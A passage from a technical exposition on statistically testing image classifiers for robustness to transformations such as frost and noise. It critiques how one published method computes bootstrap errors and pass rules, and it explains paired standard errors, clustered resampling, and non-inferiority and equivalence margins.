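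The method has to fill in the bins that lack images. For shot noise, these bins make up 41% of the scale, and the curve there depends on its fixed starting point and the values further along. The curve also cannot rise, so it cannot show a mild change improving accuracy. In the brightening example, it would put accuracy at 94% instead of 95% for the mild half, giving a loss of about 2 points, whereas a plain equal-weight average gives 1.5. Drawing pairs evenly across Δv from the start would remove the gaps. The paper outlines a way to do this by repeatedly estimating which parameter values produce which visual change, but says it would take too much computation.

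Giving every degree of a transformation equal weight also treats them all as equally important. Nothing suggests that a car's camera encounters every degree of frost equally often. A tester could use another distribution, such as one that favours heavy snow for use in the Arctic.

### Generated weather and failure points

*CNS-Bench* replaces the usual filters with a diffusion model, a program that generates images from text. Dünkel and colleagues use small add-on modules as sliders to increase the snow or fog in a scene while keeping most of its layout. Their dataset has about 192,000 images, covering 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes of weather or artistic style. The results look more like real weather than a frost texture pasted over a photograph does, but the slider setting doesn't measure visual change, so equal steps may not look equal to people.

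A generator can also produce images that no longer show the object, so its changes need a limit, as they do in the 2022 method, where the tolerated range provides one. Here an automatic filter removes unsuitable images without a human experiment. On images that the researchers had labelled by hand, it removed 88% of those that no longer showed the right class and 12% of those that still did. An earlier kind of filter, which uses a model called CLIP to score how well the image matches a text description, removed 90% and 36% respectively. The good images that it wrongly discarded tended to be the hard ones, so the classifier's accuracy appeared to fall less than it really did. Setting the limit on Δv too low can also make the fall in accuracy look smaller than it is.

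Dünkel and colleagues also record a failure point for each image, the lowest setting at which the classifier gets it wrong. They recommend reporting accuracy at several settings because the ranking of classifiers can change from one setting to another. Readers can then weight the settings by how often they expect each one to occur. In the brightening example, a reader who expects severe glare in 5% of images would calculate a gain of 0.75 points, while one who expects it in 40% would calculate a loss of 1 point from the same accuracies.

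## How bootstrap batches give an estimate and its error

Accuracy loss is the classifier's accuracy on the original images minus its accuracy on the transformed ones. In the example, the loss on 2,000 images is 1.0 percentage point. Other photographs, or different random frost on the same ones, might give 0.4 or 1.7 points, so the tester needs to know how much the loss varies before relying on one estimate.

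Hu and colleagues measure the scatter with the bootstrap, a resampling method that the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. The ordinary bootstrap draws full-sized test sets, but they draw many small batches, which changes the meaning of the error they report.

### The ordinary bootstrap

The most direct way to find a standard error would be to collect a thousand new test sets, calculate the loss on each and take the standard deviation of the results. Nobody can afford that. Efron's idea was to treat the one available test set as if it were the population, and to have a computer draw new test sets from it. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, lists the steps for programs that classify texts, and they are the same for images:

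1. From a test set of N images, draw N at random with replacement, so that the same image can come up more than once.
2. Calculate the score on the images drawn.
3. Repeat many times, for example 1,000.

The standard deviation of the 1,000 scores estimates the standard error. Images are drawn with replacement, so a typical resample leaves out about 736 of the 2,000 images and includes others two or three times. Without replacement, every resample would contain the same 2,000 images and give the same score. Each resample has to be as large as the test set whose error the tester wants to know, because an average over few images varies more than an average over many.

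For accuracy on the 2,000 originals, this procedure gives a standard error of about 0.0053, the same as the formula for a proportion. A tester who wants only that figure can use the formula instead. The bootstrap is more useful for scores whose standard error has no convenient formula. Anglin gives the example of F1, which combines precision and recall into one number.

Agreement loss is another such score, because the program must rank the pairs by visual change and separate the lowest 5% before comparing agreement. The bootstrap repeats the whole calculation, including the ranking, on each resample. Suppose that in the example the label changes in one of the 100 least-changed pairs and in 119 of the other 1,900. Agreement is then 99.0% in the baseline and 94.0% overall, a loss of 5.0 points, and the bootstrap standard error is about 1.1 points. About three-quarters of the variance (the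 square of the standard error) comes from the 100 baseline pairs.

Because the resamples are random, the standard error calculated from them is slightly uncertain, by about 5% with 200 resamples and 2% with 1,000. More resamples add very little computation when each image has one fixed transformed version, because the classifier labels every image only once and the program then resamples the stored results.

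### Two hundred batches of fifty

The version in the 2022 paper has two settings, the number of batches n and the number of images per batch k. For each transformation, it works as follows:

1. Draw k images from the test set with replacement.
2. Transform each one with a random parameter setting, keeping the visual change within the tolerated range.
3. Run the classifier and calculate, for this batch, the two accuracies or the two agreement scores that the requirement compares.
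4. Repeat until there are n batches.
5. For each score, take the mean over the n batches as the estimate and the standard deviation over the batches as its error.
6. Subtract one mean from the other to get the loss, and combine their errors σ₀ and σₜ into σ = √(σ₀² + σₜ²).

In their worked example, Hu and colleagues use n = 200 and k = 50, which makes 10,000 pairs. The pass rule requires the estimated loss plus 1.645σ to be at or below zero, so an error in σ can change the result as easily as an error in the loss.

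Each time the program draws an image, it gives the image a new parameter setting. With 10,000 draws from 2,000 images, each image would appear five times on average, usually with a different amount of frost each time. This covers far more settings than one fixed version per image, but the classifier has to run again on every draw.

The worked example draws from the ImageNet validation set, which contains 50,000 photographs. If all of them were available to the program, 10,000 draws would include about 9,060 different photographs and leave about 41,000 unused.

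Batches of 50 are too small to measure agreement well, because the baseline uses only the least-changed 5% of each batch, which is two or three pairs. With two pairs, a batch's baseline agreement can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. This matters less in larger batches.

### Batch spread, standard error and Monte Carlo error

The standard deviation in step 5 is the batch spread, which measures how much a score varies from one batch of k images to another. The standard error instead measures how much the result would vary from one complete test set to another. The Monte Carlo error measures how much the mean over the batches would vary if the program ran again on the same test set with new random draws.

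In the example, the two accuracies have variances per image of 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.0564 and 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.0651. Adding them, as step 6 does, gives 0.1215 for the loss. Dividing this by the right number of images and taking the square root gives each of the three errors:

- batch spread = √(0.1215 / 50) = 0.049
- standard error = √(0.1215 / 2,000) = 0.0078
- Monte Carlo error = √(0.1215 / 10,000) = 0.0035

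The batch spread of 4.9 percentage points estimates the standard error for a test set of only 50 images, the size of one batch. The standard error for all 2,000 images is the batch spread multiplied by √(k/N), where k is the batch size and N is the number of test images. Here √(50/2,000) is 0.158, so the standard error is 0.049 × 0.158, or about 0.0078. Without the conversion, the error would be 6.3 times too large, or about 32 times too large for a test set of 50,000 images.

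A tester can also make the unconverted figure smaller without collecting new photographs, by raising k. Going from 50 to 200 halves it. At k = 20,000, each batch would contain every image ten times on average, and the batch spread would be 0.0025, about a third of the standard error. Hu and colleagues advise that larger values of n and k make the results more accurate, which is true of the mean over the batches. But k also sets the size of the error used in the pass rule, while a larger n only makes that error steadier. Two testers with the same classifier and photographs could therefore reach opposite verdicts because one chose batches of 50 and the other batches of 5,000.

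Dividing the batch spread by √n, where n is the number of batches, gives the Monte Carlo error of the batches' mean, here 0.049 / √200 = 0.0035. The tester can use it to decide whether to run more batches. It cannot replace the standard error, because all 200 batches come from the same 2,000 photographs. Running 20,000 batches would reduce the Monte Carlo error to 0.00035, but the tester would know no more about other photographs.

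When each image has one fixed transformed version, the mean over the batches approaches the loss on the complete test set as the number of batches grows. The tester can calculate that loss directly, without resampling, which eliminates Monte Carlo error from the estimate.

The published results probably show Monte Carlo error. ResNet50's accuracy on original photographs should not depend on which transformation is applied afterwards, yet Hu and colleagues list it as 99.53% for Gaussian noise, 99.56% for brightness, 99.57% for frost and 99.61% for defocus blur. With 10,000 draws for each transformation, the Monte Carlo error of such an accuracy is about 0.07 percentage points, enough to explain these differences. The differences also show that the program did not measure accuracy once on the full validation set and reuse the result.

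### Pairing each image with its transformed version

Step 6 combines the two errors as if accuracy before and after the transformation had been measured on different photographs, but this test uses the same 2,000 photographs for both. An image that is hard to recognise tends to be hard in both versions, so a batch that happens to contain many hard images has low accuracy both before and after. Much of this shared variation cancels when the program subtracts one accuracy from the other.

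To account for it, give each image a value D:

- D = 1 if the classifier is right before the transformation and wrong after it (60 images);
- D = −1 if it is wrong before and right after (40 images);
- D = 0 if it is right both times or wrong both times (1,900 images).

The average of D is (60 − 40) / 2,000 = 0.010, which is the accuracy loss. The average of D² is 100 / 2,000 = 0.05, because D² is 1 for every discordant pair and 0 for the rest. The variance of D is therefore 0.05 − 0.010² = 0.0499. Writing b for the 60 losses and c for the 40 gains, the standard error is

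√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N = √(100 − 0.2) / 2,000 = 0.0050.

The unpaired calculation gave 0.0078. To get an equally small standard error from unrelated images, the tester would need about 4,870 originals and as many transformed images.

The same result follows from the general rule for the variance of a difference, which adds the two variances and subtracts twice the covariance. The covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is the share of images correct both times minus the product of the two accuracies, 0.91 − 0.94 × 0.93 = 0.0358. The variance of the difference is therefore 0.0564 + 0.0651 − 2 × 0.0358 = 0.0499. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) derives a rule with the same covariance term for comparing two models on one dataset. It also covers scores such as F1 that are not simple averages.

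Pairing reduces all three kinds of error in the same proportion:

| Kind of error | Depends on | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch spread | k = 50 images per batch | 0.049 | 0.032 |
| Standard error | N = 2,000 images in the test set | 0.0078 | 0.0050 |
| Monte Carlo error | n × k = 10,000 draws | 0.0035 | 0.0022 |

The program already has the data for the paired column. Each batch contains the original images and their transformed versions, so the program can calculate the loss in accuracy within each batch and take the standard deviation of the 200 losses. Hu and colleagues instead take the standard deviation of each accuracy separately, which discards the information about which images went together, and then combine the two.

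The gain from pairing depends on the number of discordant pairs, which the two accuracies do not determine. Accuracies of 94.0% and 93.0% can come from as few as 20 discordant pairs, all of them losses, which gives a standard error of 0.0022. They can also come from 260, if no image is wrong both times, which gives a standard error of 0.0081, slightly more than the unpaired figure. To calculate the correct error, readers therefore need more than the two accuracies and the number of images. Reporting the counts b and c as well would be enough. For a classifier with two labels, reporting prediction agreement on the same pairs would also be enough, because every changed label makes a discordant pair.

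For agreement loss, assuming independence distorts the error estimate much less. The baseline pairs are only a twentieth of all the pairs, so the data behind the two agreement scores overlap little. In the example with 99.0% baseline agreement, combining the errors as if they were independent gives 0.0113, compared with 0.0108 when the overlap is taken into account.

### Several transformed versions of one photograph

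So far, each image in the example has had one transformed version. A tester short of labelled photographs may make five or twenty versions of each, with different settings. This gives 10,000 or 40,000 pairs, but they all come from the same 2,000 photographs.

The results then vary for two reasons. Photographs differ from one another. A car filling the frame may survive any amount of tolerated frost, while a distant one may be lost under most settings. The settings also produce different results on the same photograph, because the frost may happen to cover the car or miss it. Write τ² for the variance between photographs, after averaging D for each one over all the allowed settings. Write ω² for the average variance between settings on a single photograph. With N photographs and r versions of each,

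standard error = √((τ² + ω²/r) / N).

More versions reduce only the part that comes from the settings. More photographs reduce both parts.

The count of discordant pairs does not determine how the example's variance of about 0.05 divides between the two sources, so suppose that τ² is 0.02 and ω² is 0.03. The table compares the correct standard error with the one a tester would get by resampling the transformed versions as if each were a separate photograph.

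| Versions per photograph | Correct standard error | Treating versions as separate photographs | Pairs counted | Independent pairs they are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 0.0036 | 0.0022 | 10,000 | 3,846 |
| 20 | 0.0033 | 0.0011 | 40,000 | 4,651 |

As the tester makes more versions, the incorrect standard error falls towards zero, but the correct one never falls below √(0.02 / 2,000) = 0.0032, the standard error that 5,000 independent pairs would give. With 20 versions, the incorrect standard error is about a third of the correct one, and an upper bound calculated from it would lie above the true loss in only about 71% of repeated samples, instead of the intended 95%.

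Resampling photographs, with all the versions of each photograph kept together, fixes this. A tester can instead use a formula, averaging D over the versions of each photograph and dividing the standard deviation of the 2,000 averages by √2,000. This standard error includes both sources of variance.

Hong and colleagues generalise this calculation to groups of unequal size, which they call clusters, such as several images from one patient. Their method adds up each cluster's deviations from the overall average, squares each total, and estimates the variance from the squares. It assumes that clusters are independent of one another but assumes nothing about how results within a cluster are related. In their simulations, intervals from this method contained the true value about as often as they should, while methods that ignored the clusters underestimated the variability.

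Sometimes the right cluster is larger than a single photograph. If the 2,000 images are frames from 100 car journeys, frames from the same journey share the weather, the camera and often the vehicles ahead. The tester should then resample journeys, which gives 100 independent units. Hong and colleagues treat the trained model as fixed, as does every calculation here, so the errors include the variation from taking new photographs but not from retraining the network.

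There are two ways to resample clustered data. The cluster bootstrap draws photographs and keeps every version of each one. The hierarchical bootstrap draws photographs, then resamples the versions of each one. Anglin compared the two methods on simulated texts grouped by person, and found the hierarchical bootstrap more accurate when each person wrote a moderate number of texts but too conservative when each wrote only a few.

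The hierarchical bootstrap is too cautious partly because the average over a few versions already contains some random variation from the settings, and drawing again among those versions adds more. With the figures above and two versions per photograph, it would give a standard error of about 0.0046 instead of the correct 0.0042. With twenty versions, it would give 0.0034 instead of 0.0033. The cluster bootstrap gives standard errors that are slightly too small when there are few clusters. This matters for the small and moderate samples that Anglin was concerned with, but the effect is negligible with 2,000 photographs, so the cluster bootstrap is the better choice for most image tests.

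The procedure with batches resembles the hierarchical bootstrap, except that it makes new versions where the hierarchical bootstrap reuses old ones. It also draws photographs first, so it doesn't make the mistake of treating versions as separate photographs. Even after conversion by √(k/N), however, the paired batch spread is not quite the error of the final estimate. It gives 0.0050, the standard error for one version per photograph. The mean over 200 batches averages about five versions of each, and its error, with both the choice of photographs and the random draws included, is

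√(0.02 / 2,000 + 0.05 / 10,000) = 0.0039.

The converted figure is therefore somewhat too large, which for a safety test is the better direction in which to be wrong.

If a tester can run the classifier 10,000 times, using 10,000 different photographs gives a standard error of 0.0022, while using five versions each of 2,000 photographs gives 0.0036. The cost of labelling new photographs may rule out the first plan for the accuracy requirement, but not for the agreement requirement, which needs no labels.

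### The reported error for ResNet50

Hu and colleagues publish the error σ for one case, ResNet50 recognising cars under Gaussian noise. Accuracy falls from 99.53% to 99.08%, a loss of 0.0045 with an error of 0.0061. Agreement is 99.6% on the least-changed pairs and 99.49% over the whole range, a loss of 0.0011 with an error of 0.0045.

The accuracies are enough to recalculate the error for accuracy loss. In batches of 50, accuracy should have a spread of √(0.9953 × 0.0047 / 50) = 0.0097 on the originals and √(0.9908 × 0.0092 / 50) = 0.0135 on the transformed images. Combining these as in step 6 gives 0.0166, nearly three times the reported 0.0061. If the paper instead reports the Monte Carlo error, the figure should be 0.0166 / √200 = 0.0012, about a fifth of the reported one. If accuracy and agreement describe the same pairs, the paired batch spread is about 0.0101, so pairing does not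 explain the gap either.

The documentation of the released code, *Requirement checking method*, lists options for the number of batches and the number of images in each, but gives no default values and no formula for the error. Its sample command uses two batches of ten images.

A later program from the same line of work offers a clue. The website *Decompovision* presents the 2023 extension of the method to programs that locate objects, and describes it as building on the earlier framework for image classification. According to its installation guide, *Download DecompoVision*, the program draws 50 batches of 200 images by default, the reverse of the 200 batches of 50 in the paper. The total is 10,000 pairs either way. If the 2022 calculations also used batches of 200, the expected errors come much closer to the reported ones:

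| Calculation | Error of accuracy loss | Error of agreement loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 0.0061 | 0.0045 |
| Batches of 50, both scores | 0.0166 | 0.041 |
| Batches of 50, both scores, divided by √200 | 0.0012 | 0.0029 |
| Batches of 200, both scores | 0.0083 | 0.021 |
| Batches of 200, score over the tested range only | 0.0068 | 0.0050 |

The agreement column shows that the reported 0.0045 cannot include the baseline's batch-to-batch spread. Even a batch of 200 has only ten baseline pairs, so one changed label lowers its baseline agreement by ten percentage points. The baseline's spread alone would be about 0.020, more than four times the reported total.

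The published baselines fit this reading. Of the 24 that Hu and colleagues list for ImageNet classifiers, 23 are exact multiples of 0.2 percentage points, the weight of one pair in 500. We would expect this if the program ranked all 10,000 pairs together and computed a single baseline from the lowest 5%, or 500 pairs. That baseline would have no spread between batches.

The last row of the table therefore comes closest. It assumes batches of 200 and an error that includes only the score on the transformed images, not the score it is compared with. Both expected figures are about a tenth higher than reported, but chance could account for the difference, because a standard deviation from only 50 batches is uncertain by 11% or 12% here. Batches of 200 with proper pairing would give 0.0050 for accuracy loss, a slightly poorer match.

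This is still a conjecture. The paper states n = 200, k = 50 and a formula that combines both scores, but neither the paper nor the documentation contains a calculation that derives 0.0061 from these. Running the released code and printing the scores for each batch could probably settle the question quickly.

None of the calculations that come near 0.0061 gives the standard error of the estimate. A better figure can be calculated for Gaussian noise because the task has only two labels, car and not car, and the tolerated range is the same for both requirements. Agreement of 99.49% means that 51 in 10,000 pairs are discordant. For accuracy to fall by 0.45 points, 48 of these must be losses and 3 gains. The paired formula then gives a standard error of √(51 − 45² / 10,000) / 10,000 = 0.0007, or at most 0.0008 after allowing for photographs that appeared more than once.

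The sample command in *Requirement checking method* checks one requirement at a time, so the accuracy and agreement figures may come from separate draws. Even in the worst case, where no photograph is wrong both before and after the noise, the standard error of the accuracy loss would be about 0.0013. The paired calculation leaves little doubt that accuracy fell, because the loss of 0.0045 is between three and six times its standard error. The paper reports an error of 0.0061, which is larger than the loss, so its test appears too imprecise to show whether accuracy fell. ResNet50 fails the requirement with either error.

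## How a one-sided confidence bound decides pass or fail

An estimated loss and its standard error give a range of true losses compatible with the data. Only the upper end of that range matters for a safety test, because a classifier that does better than expected on frosted images is not a safety problem.

If the estimates from repeated test sets are normally distributed around the true loss with standard deviation σ, only 5% of them fall more than 1.645σ below it. Adding 1.645σ to the estimate therefore gives a one-sided upper 95% bound, which is at or above the true loss for 95% of test sets. A two-sided 95% interval uses 1.96 instead of 1.645 because it leaves out 2.5% at each end.

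Hu and colleagues pass a classifier only if

estimated loss + 1.645 × error ≤ 0.

For ResNet50 under Gaussian noise, the reported accuracy loss is 0.0045 with an error of 0.0061, which gives a bound of 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145. The agreement loss is 0.0011 with an error of 0.0045, which gives a bound of 0.0085. Both bounds are above zero, so ResNet50 fails both requirements.

### Preserved, lost or undecided

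The same figures do not show that ResNet50 got worse. Subtracting 1.645 times the reported error gives a lower bound of −0.0055 for accuracy loss and −0.0063 for agreement loss. Based on that error, accuracy under noise could have risen by about half a percentage point. "Fail" means only that the test did not show that accuracy was preserved, which may be because the classifier got worse or because the error is large.

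A tester can separate these cases by using both bounds and three verdicts:

- preserved, if the upper bound is at or below the largest acceptable loss, which is zero in the 2022 rule;
- lost, if the lower bound is above that limit;
- undecided, if the limit lies between the two bounds.

The chance of a wrong verdict is still at most 5%, because only one of the two verdicts can be wrong for any given true loss. That verdict is "lost" when the true loss is within the limit and "preserved" when it is beyond the limit.

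Whether ResNet50 passes on accuracy depends on which standard error the tester uses. The paired calculation gave a standard error of about 0.0007, far below the reported 0.0061. For agreement, the standard error is about 0.0028 if the tester treats the 10,000 pairs as independent and uses a single baseline of 500.

| Loss and error used | Estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
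| Accuracy, reported error (0.0061) | 0.0045 | −0.0055 | 0.0145 | undecided |
| Accuracy, paired standard error (0.0007) | 0.0045 | 0.0033 | 0.0057 | lost |
| Agreement, reported error (0.0045) | 0.0011 | −0.0063 | 0.0085 | undecided |
| Agreement, standard error (0.0028) | 0.0011 | −0.0035 | 0.0057 | undecided |

The 2022 rule returns "fail" for all four rows, but an engineer would want to improve the classifier after a "lost" verdict and test it on more images after an "undecided" one.

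Researchers also make the opposite mistake of reading an undecided result as proof that nothing changed. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, note that papers often call two training methods equally good because two or three runs of each showed no significant difference. In their example, they compare two methods by AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The averages differed by less than 0.006, but with two runs per method the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to +0.043. In a simulation with the same variability, an experiment of that size had only about a 3% chance of showing that the methods agreed to within 0.01.

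### How often the rule passes a classifier

If the error in the rule is the true standard error σ of the estimate, the chance of passing depends only on the true loss Δ measured in standard errors:

P(pass) = Φ(−Δ/σ − 1.645),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z.

| True change in accuracy | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Loss of 1 standard error | 0.4% |
| No change | 5% |
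| Gain of 1 standard error | 26% |
| Gain of 1.645 standard errors | 50% |
| Gain of 2.49 standard errors | 80% |
| Gain of 3.29 standard errors | 95% |

A classifier with a true loss of exactly zero meets the requirement as Hu and colleagues define it, yet it fails the test 95% of the time. More photographs reduce σ but don't lower the failure rate, because zero divided by a smaller σ is still zero.

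To have an 80% chance of passing, a classifier needs a true gain of 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 standard errors, where 0.842 is the value below which 80% of a standard normal distribution lies. In the example with 2,000 images and a paired standard error of 0.0050, this is 1.2 percentage points. A classifier that is right on 94.0% of clean photographs would have to be right on about 95.2% of the frosted ones, although few engineers would take "accuracy should not decrease" to require an improvement.

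The unpaired error makes the rule stricter still. A classifier that is right on 94.0% of the originals and never changes a label under the transformation has an estimated loss of zero in every sample. Its paired error is also zero, because there are no discordant pairs, so the bound is zero and the classifier passes. If the tester instead combines the two accuracies' spreads over batches of 50, the error is √(2 × 0.0564 / 50) = 0.047 and the bound is 0.078. The classifier would then fail every time, even though the transformation never changes its predictions.

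### Where a perfect classifier fails

Large errors can put a pass out of reach altogether. Suppose the tester uses the batch spread as the error, as the 2022 formula prescribes, and the classifier labels every transformed image correctly. Then mₜ = 1, and the transformed accuracy has no spread, because it is 100% in every batch. Only the spread of the original accuracy remains, which for batches of k independent images is √(m₀(1 − m₀)/k). The classifier passes if

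(m₀ − 1) + 1.645 √(m₀(1 − m₀)/k) ≤ 0.

Moving the first term to the right and squaring both sides gives 2.706 m₀(1 − m₀)/k ≤ (1 − m₀)². Dividing by m₀(1 − m₀) leaves

(1 − m₀)/m₀ ≥ 2.706/k.

If the left side is smaller than the right, the classifier fails despite its perfect score, because it made too few errors on the original images for eliminating those errors to outweigh the spread. Solving for m₀ shows that a classifier with a perfect score passes only if its original accuracy is at most k/(k + 2.706).

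| Images per batch (k) | Original accuracy above which no classifier can pass |
|---|---|
| 10 | 78.7% |
| 50 | 94.9% |
| 200 | 98.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 99.97% |

The classifier in the example has an accuracy of 94.0%, just under the ceiling for batches of 50, so it could pass only by reaching about 99.7% on the transformed images.

The original accuracies that Hu and colleagues list are all above 99%, so under their formula none of their classifiers could have passed the accuracy requirement with batches of 50 or 200 images. ResNet50, at 99.53%, would have needed batches of at least 574 images to pass even with a perfect score. Under the stated settings, training on images covering the human-tolerated range could not have enabled a model to pass, however well it worked, although Hu and colleagues suggest that it might. They write that it is not surprising that no model passed,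 because none had been trained on such images.

ResNet50 needs a separate check because its reported error of 0.0061 is smaller than batches of 50 should produce. Its accuracy can rise by at most 1 − 0.9953 = 0.0047. If the error stayed at 0.0061, the best achievable bound would be −0.0047 + 0.0100 = 0.0053, which fails. That bound is too high, since a perfect score on the noisy images would remove their share of the error. If the reported error combines both accuracies in proportion to their binomial variances, the original images contribute 0.00355, and the best bound is −0.0047 + 1.645 × 0.00355 = 0.0011, which still fails.

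That conclusion holds only if the reported error includes the spread of the original accuracy. The sizes of the published errors suggest that the program may have left it out. In that case, a perfect classifier would have an error of zero and would pass. Passing would still be hard. With batches of 200, ResNet50 would need about 99.9% accuracy under noise, so it would have to misclassify roughly a fifth as many noisy photographs as clean ones.

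Agreement has no such ceiling. A classifier that keeps every label has an agreement loss of zero with no spread, so its bound is zero and it passes. But a single changed label can be enough to fail it. Suppose 10,000 pairs share one baseline, the 500 least-altered pairs, and the tester uses the correct standard error. If the classifier changes one label outside the baseline, its loss is 0.0001 and it fails. If it changes three labels, all in the baseline, its bound is −0.0003 and it passes, although it is less stable.

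### A margin fixed in advance

The standard remedy is a non-inferiority test, in which the tester decides before the experiment how large a loss is harmless. That loss is the margin, δ. The null hypothesis, the claim that stands until the data contradict it, is that the true loss is δ or more. The tester rejects it, and passes the classifier, if

estimated loss + 1.645 × standard error < δ.

An ordinary significance test starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that there is no loss. Small samples rarely provide enough evidence to reject a null hypothesis, so a classifier tested on few images will usually pass an ordinary test and fail a non-inferiority test. Hu and colleagues require evidence before a classifier can pass, as a non-inferiority test does, which is right for safety. But they set δ at zero, and Hong and colleagues would class that as a superiority test, which looks for evidence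 of an actual improvement.

A classifier whose true loss equals the margin δ passes 5% of the time, and one with a larger loss passes less often, so any classifier with an unacceptable loss has at most a 5% chance of passing. With a margin of 2 percentage points and a standard error of 0.0050, a classifier with no true loss passes 99% of the time, compared with 5% when the margin is zero. A classifier with a true loss of 1 point passes 64% of the time, one with a loss of 2 points passes 5% of the time, and one with a loss of 3 points passes about once in 7,000 tests.

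The margin does not make the choice of error any less important. For the 2,000 images, with an estimated loss of 0.010 and δ = 0.02, the four candidates give these results:

| Error used | Size | Upper bound | Below 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch spread, k = 50 | 0.049 | 0.091 | no |
| Standard error, unpaired | 0.0078 | 0.023 | no |
| Standard error, paired | 0.0050 | 0.018 | yes |
| Monte Carlo error, unpaired, 10,000 draws | 0.0035 | 0.016 | yes, but invalid |

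Only the paired bound is a sound basis for the verdict. A bound built from the Monte Carlo error happens to give the same verdict here, but that error shrinks as batches are added, so with enough batches the bound nearly equals the estimate. A classifier whose true loss equals the margin would then pass about half the time instead of 5% of the time.

The paired lower bound is 0.002, so these data show that the transformation reduces accuracy, but by less than two points. With a margin of zero, the verdict would be "lost".

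Hong and colleagues give a real example of a verdict changing in this way. They trained a small classifier to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from smartphone sensors, and tested whether its score exceeded a benchmark of 0.755. It scored 0.774 on data from 25 people. Treating every measurement as independent gave a standard error of 0.004 and a lower bound of 0.766, so the classifier convincingly beat the benchmark. But measurements from the same person resemble each other. Allowing for this raised the standard error to 0.020 and lowered the bound to 0.74, below the benchmark, so the data no longer showed that the classifier beat it. A tester who counts twenty frosted versions of one photograph as twenty independent photographs makes the same mistake.

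### How large the margin should be

The argument for a zero margin is that people show no measurable loss within the tolerated range, so a machine that takes over their task should show none either. Fixing the margin at zero also prevents anyone from negotiating a larger one. Hu and colleagues concede that this standard may seem too hard for a machine to meet, but they keep it so that the comparison between people and machines is fair.

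A small margin can also allow a large relative increase in errors. If a classifier is wrong on 6% of clean photographs, a margin of 2 points lets its errors rise by a third. ResNet50 is wrong on only 0.47% of them, so the same margin would allow more than five times as many errors. It would pass even with the reported error, because its upper bound is 1.45 points. A margin in percentage points therefore has to be chosen with the classifier's error rate on clean photographs in mind.

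The comparison with people is less fair than it looks because the test that sets the tolerated range can easily miss a small drop in human performance. A fairer design would apply the same margin, δ, to people and the classifier. The tolerated range would end where the upper bound on the human loss exceeds δ, and the classifier would pass only if the upper bound on its own loss stayed below δ. The ranges would probably be shorter, and a pass would be more informative.

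Recent work agrees that the margin has to come from the application. Hong and colleagues want it to reflect a difference that matters in practice, judged from knowledge of the field. Knopov and Shvai define it as the smallest difference that would change the practical decision. They reject falling back on the smallest difference the experiment can detect, which would let a tester with little data adopt a large margin. In their comparison of training methods, they chose a margin of 0.01 AUROC because a smaller gain would not justify the extra work of the more complicated method. For a car's camera, the margin could depend on how many additional missed vehicles the rest of the system can tolerate.

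Published margins don't always meet this standard. Knopov and Shvai say that the earlier study behind their example adopted its margin only at the analysis stage. In the smartphone study, Hong and colleagues chose a margin of 0.036 to suit the few people available, and present it only as an illustration. They used it to compare a light model of 10 decision trees with a fuller one of 100. The light model scored 0.072 lower, with a standard error of 0.013, and failed. The lower bound on the loss is about 0.051, which is above the margin, so the three-way verdict would be "lost" rather than "undecided".

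A tiny difference can decide whether a result close to the margin passes or fails. Knopov and Shvai compared two settings for training a language model on a sentiment task, using 25 matched pairs of runs. The 90% interval for the difference in accuracy was 0.0067 to 0.0101. It fits within a margin of 0.02, but its upper end exceeds a margin of 0.01 by 0.0001. They recommend publishing the interval next to the margin, so that readers who would have chosen a different margin can draw their own conclusion. For a robustness test, this means reporting both bounds along with the pass or fail result.

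### When a gain matters too

A non-inferiority test accepts any gain in accuracy. This suits most robustness tests, but a tester may want to know whether accuracy changes in either direction. For instance, if adding artificial frost to the images raises accuracy by five points, the classifier may be relying on something in the artificial frost that real frost lacks.

An equivalence test checks for both losses and gains. Its null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least δ in either direction. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against a loss of δ and the other against a gain of δ, and both must reject at the 5% level. This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval, from the lower 95% bound to the upper 95% bound, lies between −δ and δ. The technique comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic medicine must show that the body absorbs it to nearly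 the same extent as the original.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, tested the same models for both non-inferiority and equivalence. They trained ten models to identify people who had had a heart attack, using answers from 442,067 respondents to a US health survey. Before testing, they set a margin of 0.005 AUROC for comparing one easily interpreted model with the other nine. It was non-inferior to all nine and, on the main set of survey questions, equivalent to eight. The ninth scored 0.0042 lower, with a 90% interval of 0.0031 to 0.0053. The interpretable model was clearly no worse than this one, but equivalence was not shown because the interval extends past 0.005, so the interpretable model may have been better by more than the margin.

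In the image example, the 90% interval for the accuracy loss is 0.002 to 0.018. The whole interval is within the margin of 0.02, so the classifier's accuracy is equivalent before and after the transformation at that margin, even though 6% of its labels change.

### Testing for a loss without labels

Photographs taken through real ice have no labels until somebody supplies them. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, run a non-inferiority test on such unlabelled data by estimating how likely each prediction is to be right:

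1. Take labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. For each, record twelve signals from the classifier's output, such as the highest class probability and the gap between the two highest scores.
2. Fit a logistic regression, a simple model that converts the signals into a probability that the prediction is correct.
3. Apply this model to a separate labelled test set and to the user's unlabelled data. The average probability on each set is an estimate of the classifier's accuracy there.
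4. Test whether the estimated accuracy on the user's data is lower by more than a margin m, using a one-sided Welch t-test, which compares the averages of two unrelated samples.

If the test rejects a loss larger than m, the verdict is "suitable"; otherwise it is "inconclusive". There is no separate verdict for a proven loss. The unpaired test is appropriate here because the two sets contain different images.

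The 5% error rate holds only if the estimated probabilities are right on average for both sets. On unfamiliar data they often are not. In the experiments, the filter frequently overestimated accuracy on the users' data, which makes a bad classifier look acceptable. Pouget and colleagues propose labelling a small sample from the user, measuring the overestimate and adjusting the margin:

adjusted margin = m + overestimate on the test set − overestimate on the user's data.

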